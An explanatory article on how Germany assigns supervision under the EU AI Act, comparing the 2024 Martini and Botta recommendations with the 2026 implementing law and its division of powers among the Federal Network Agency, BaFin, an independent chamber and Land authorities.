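Member states can choose their own AI authorities, and they have done so in different ways. Spain founded a new agency before the text of the Act was final, and France began adding an AI department to its data protection authority. Germany had not decided by May 2024, when Martini and Botta recommended the Federal Network Agency, provided it became more independent. The law that took effect in July 2026 follows their choice of agency much more closely than their call for greater independence.

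### The case for one federal authority

The Länder carry out most market surveillance in Germany. Their trade inspectorates check the safety of work equipment and consumer goods, a tradition that began with Prussian factory inspectors in 1853. Federal bodies cover particular fields, such as vehicles or medicines. Martini and Botta put the total at up to 80 authorities and say this makes enforcement inconsistent.

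The study cites data protection as a warning for AI supervision. Eighteen German authorities apply the GDPR: one federal, two in Bavaria and one in each of the other Länder. The more authorities interpret a law, the more likely they are to disagree, and a company that sells one program nationwide may then have to comply with several interpretations of the same article. The study gives no examples of conflicting decisions, so it shows that the risk is plausible but not how much harm it does.

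A single federal authority would also concentrate expertise in its own staff and in the courts that hear appeals against its decisions. Companies and citizens would have one contact. Germany has one vote on the AI Board, and the authority that enforces the Act could cast it. For the same reasons, Martini and Botta wanted one body to monitor the market and approve notified bodies.

They wanted financial, vehicle and data protection authorities to share their knowledge with it through a network, an idea the Data Ethics Commission had proposed in 2019. Six federal authorities had started a "digital cluster" in early 2024 that could serve as the network's core.

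### What the constitution allows

Under Articles 30 and 83 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, the Länder normally carry out both federal law and EU regulations. The federation can depart from this rule for private companies. Article 74 lets it legislate on civil law and the economy, and Martini and Botta consider national rules on AI supervision necessary to preserve legal and economic unity, which is the condition set by Article 72(2). Where the federation may legislate, Article 87(3) allows it to set up a federal authority or give the task to an existing one, but not to add regional offices.

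However, an ordinary federal statute cannot put a federal authority in charge of supervising AI in a Land's public bodies, such as facial recognition in its police force or a chatbot in a town hall, because supervising its own administration is a core part of a Land's statehood. Martini and Botta see two ways around this.

One way is a treaty between the federation and the Länder. But the constitution forbids a third level of government between the two, and every official decision must be clearly attributable to one of them. A joint body that only coordinated the existing authorities would be legally safer but slow. If it issued decisions to outsiders, it would raise serious constitutional doubts. The other way is to amend the Basic Law, for instance with a new Article 91f on joint tasks. That would need two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments.

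Without a treaty or an amendment, either of which would take unusual political effort, the Länder would have to supervise AI in their own and their municipalities' offices. Martini and Botta suggest the Land data protection commissioners for this. In that case, even their preferred model would have left Germany with one authority for the private sector and others for much of the public sector.

### Four candidates

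Martini and Botta advised against creating a new agency because it would have spent the Act's first years setting up procedures and competing for scarce specialists. It might also have cost more, and existing authorities would have had another body to coordinate with. Its advantages would have been more autonomy and a clearly defined remit. The high-risk rules have since been postponed, which would have given a new agency more time to set up, but it would still have had to compete for specialists.

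They compared four existing federal authorities:

| Criterion | Federal Cartel Office | Federal Office for Information Security | Federal Data Protection Commissioner | Federal Network Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Experience in promoting innovation | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Already works across sectors | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Experience with product safety | No | Yes | No | Yes |
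| Experience with notification | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Federal Cartel Office, which enforces competition law, already deals with every industry and with large digital companies. Its case against Facebook showed that it could take data protection law into account. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has experience with product testing and has had a centre for AI since 2019. But neither was independent enough, because the economics ministry supervised the Cartel Office and the interior ministry supervised the BSI. Martini and Botta thought it would breach EU law to give either of them the task under those arrangements.

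The remaining two candidates differ on only two criteria in the table, and neither comes out ahead overall. The Data Protection Commissioner is ahead on independence, and the Network Agency is ahead on product safety, where it already monitors radio equipment and electromagnetic compatibility.

The Network Agency passed the independence test because EU law was already making it more independent. It was under the economics ministry, but EU energy law required it to be free from political influence, and the Digital Services Act required complete independence for its new role as coordinator for online platforms. Part of the agency therefore already had to be free of ministerial supervision. Martini and Botta wanted the same for AI supervision, with freedom from instructions, a position outside the normal hierarchy, and sole control over staffing decisions. They also thought complete independence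 for the whole agency was worth considering later.

They chose the agency mainly because its purpose is not tied to protecting one particular fundamental right, so they expected it to balance the control of risks with openness to innovation. Their recommendation applies if the federation wants to treat AI supervision mainly as the supervision of products and the economy, separate from data protection. A legislature that saw the Act chiefly as protection for fundamental rights could accept most of their analysis and still choose a different authority.

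### The case for the data protection authorities

The Federal Data Protection Commissioner argued in the office's annual report for 2023 that data protection authorities should supervise AI. Martini and Botta themselves give many of the reasons for this. Data protection authorities are already involved whenever AI systems process personal data. They enforce the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and they both advise and inspect companies. They are completely independent, so no reform would be necessary. The EU also chose a data protection authority to supervise its own institutions, although this does not bind the member states.

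Martini and Botta agreed that the Commissioner was suitable. The federation could have made the office responsible for AI in the private sector, with the Land commissioners supervising Land and municipal bodies. But Martini and Botta objected that an authority that protects personal data could face a conflict of interest if it also had to promote innovation. They also argued that the apparent advantage of having one office for AI and data protection would largely disappear, because the Land authorities, not the federal Commissioner, supervise data protection in most private companies.

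The second objection is correct and removes an advantage of the Commissioner, but it doesn't favor the Network Agency, because a company would also deal with two authorities if the agency supervised its AI. The first objection applies to the Network Agency too, since the Act gives both tasks to any authority in this role. An agency without a special duty to protect fundamental rights may find the two tasks easier to reconcile, but people affected by a hiring or credit-scoring program could reasonably see that as a drawback.

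### What the 2026 law provides

The ministry for digital affairs produced a draft in September 2025, after the EU's deadline for naming authorities had passed. The government's bill reached the Bundestag in March 2026. In committee, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD approved an amended version, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Bundestag passed it on 11 June and the Bundesrat cleared it on 10 July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). Pappelbaum reports in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026) that an attempt to send it to the two chambers' mediation committee had failed.

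The enacted text, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), has been in force since 29 July 2026. It divides market surveillance as follows:

- **The Federal Network Agency** is responsible wherever the law does not name another authority. This covers most stand-alone high-risk systems of private companies.
- **Existing product authorities**, federal or Land, also check the AI in the products they already supervise, such as toys and lifts.
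- **The financial regulator BaFin** supervises AI directly connected with the regulated business of banks, insurers and similar companies.
- **An independent chamber at the Network Agency** supervises high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes.
- **Authorities chosen by each Land** supervise AI that Land and municipal bodies provide or use, as well as AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.

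The Network Agency is also the single point of contact and the central complaints office, and it runs at least one regulatory sandbox. Its new coordination centre advises the other authorities and works towards a uniform interpretation of the Act. The main question was who should supervise the private sector, and the legislature chose the authority that Martini and Botta had recommended. Their study may have influenced the choice, but the agency was already becoming Germany's main digital regulator.

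The law is much less centralised than they wanted. In committee, the AfD complained of six federal and sixteen Land authorities. The KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, welcomed the central contact point but criticised the division of supervision among the Länder in its statement *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In an opinion that the Bundesregierung (2026) passed on to the Bundestag, the Bundesrat objected that the bill failed to meet the principle of "one authority, one product".

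Martini and Botta had used almost the same slogan to argue for a central AI authority. For AI inside a product, however, the slogan also supports leaving supervision to the existing product authorities. If an inspector already checks a lift, a separate AI authority would subject the manufacturer to a second inspector. The legislature's choice is sensible, although dozens of product authorities will need some knowledge of AI. The separate treatment of Land bodies follows directly from the constitutional limit the study described.

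The enacted law departs more clearly on the approval of notified bodies. The ministry draft had made the Network Agency responsible where no one else was, but the enacted law does not. Existing notifying authorities keep their product areas. The BSI takes on the task for biometric systems until Germany names the authority required by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products. That authority then takes over. The national accreditation body assesses and monitors the organisations that test these systems. The practical loss is probably small, but the BSI is one of the authorities that Martini and Botta had ruled out for lack of independence, and they apply the independence requirement to notifying authorities too.

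A special rule for the federal tax administration is harder to defend. The Network Agency may act against a federal tax authority's AI only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the ministry has not agreed by a deadline the agency sets, the ministry becomes responsible for the case. It can therefore take over a case against its own administration by withholding agreement. This contradicts complete independence and is hard to reconcile even with the weaker reading that Article 70 requires only impartial administration.

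### The independent chamber

The chamber has three members, the president and vice-presidents of the Network Agency, and decides by simple majority. Under the law, it acts with complete independence and takes no instructions. While working for the chamber, agency staff answer only to its members. The chamber reports to the Bundestag every year. It does not review whether the police met the conditions for using a system in an individual case.

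The ministry draft also gave the chamber power over Land authorities. Botta, writing without Martini in March 2026, calls that version unconstitutional because it interfered with the Länder's control of their own administration. The government's bill removed the problem by leaving the supervision of Land bodies to Land authorities.

Botta still thought the chamber in the bill violated Article 74(8), which reserves these sensitive areas for data protection authorities or equivalent bodies. He doubted that the chamber was an authority, since the agency's own leaders would run it with the agency's staff and money. Even if it was one, he thought the wording might not allow a state to create a new body for this purpose, though he conceded that other language versions are more open. He also found that the chamber lacked a separate budget and that its members needed no legal qualification in data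 protection.

The last point is the strongest, because anyone can check it against the text of the law. On the second point, Botta cites Hartmann, who annotates Article 74 in Martini and Wendehorst's commentary, as disagreeing with the restrictive reading. Neither opinion can be attributed to Martini. The Left objected in committee that the chamber can hardly be independent of the Network Agency, because the people who lead the agency also make up the chamber. The Greens wanted a separate independent office like the one for online platforms.

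Botta would have preferred to give these areas to the data protection authorities. The Bundestag did not change the chamber's composition, budget or qualifications, so his objections to the bill also apply to the enacted law.

### Botta's other criticisms

Botta supported the choice of the Network Agency but found four further groups of defects in the bill. The Bundestag did not fully correct any of them.

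Martini wanted a binding procedure for resolving disagreements between authorities, modelled on the one in the GDPR. The Bundestag added a committee in which federal and Land authorities can coordinate, and it allowed the coordination centre to offer training and recommendations on its own initiative. These changes should help, but neither the committee nor the centre has an express power to settle disputes.

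Neither the bill nor the enacted law guarantees complete independence outside the chamber, whether for the Network Agency's ordinary market surveillance or for the product authorities. The condition Martini and Botta attached to their 2024 recommendation therefore remains unmet for most private-sector AI.

A company that wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox needs approval, but the test counts as approved if the company receives no answer within 30 days. Botta asked the legislature to define "answer", because even a confirmation of receipt might qualify. Otherwise an overworked authority could let badly checked tests go ahead. The Bundestag left the word undefined. It added a general evaluation of the supervisory structure, but not the review of this rule that Botta had requested. It also did not take up his call for sandboxes shared with other countries.

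The German law exempts public bodies from all fines. Botta considers this a breach of Article 99(8) of the Act, which in his reading lets member states decide how to fine public bodies but not whether to. He contrasts this with the corresponding GDPR provision, which expressly lets them decide both. He also asked for a public register of AI used by the state, but the register the Bundestag created is closed to the public and covers only critical infrastructure. He proposed a permanent advisory council as well. Instead, the Bundestag's digital committee will consult experts and civil society twice a year.

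The government must complete its first evaluation within 18 months of the law's entry into force, by late January 2028. The rules for Annex III systems may by then have applied for less than two months, if they start on the latest planned date, so the evaluation can examine how the authorities cooperate but will hardly show whether they supervise high-risk systems well. A second evaluation is due after three years.

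### Example: a program that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and both a private engineering firm and a Land ministry use it. The program is a high-risk system that the provider assesses itself, so no notified body is involved.

Under the 2026 law, the Network Agency is responsible for the engineering firm because employment is not among the chamber's areas. Martini and Botta's 2024 advice would also have made the agency responsible. The data protection authority of the firm's Land continues to check how the firm handles applicants' personal data.

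Martini and Botta advised that the central authority could supervise the ministry too if a state treaty or a constitutional amendment allowed it. Otherwise, a Land authority would be responsible, preferably the data protection commissioner. The enacted law makes Land authorities responsible but lets each Land choose which one, so the same program may have a different supervisor in Bavaria than in Hamburg. The Network Agency probably remains responsible for supervising the software company's duties as provider, in which case two authorities would have to work together if the ranking turned out to be discriminatory.

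Once Article 86 applies, the Network Agency can fine the firm up to 50,000 euros for failing to give a rejected applicant the explanation the article requires. The ministry has the same duty, but no authority can fine it. The applicant can complain about either employer to the Network Agency, which must forward a complaint about the ministry to the Land authority and tell the applicant that it has done so.
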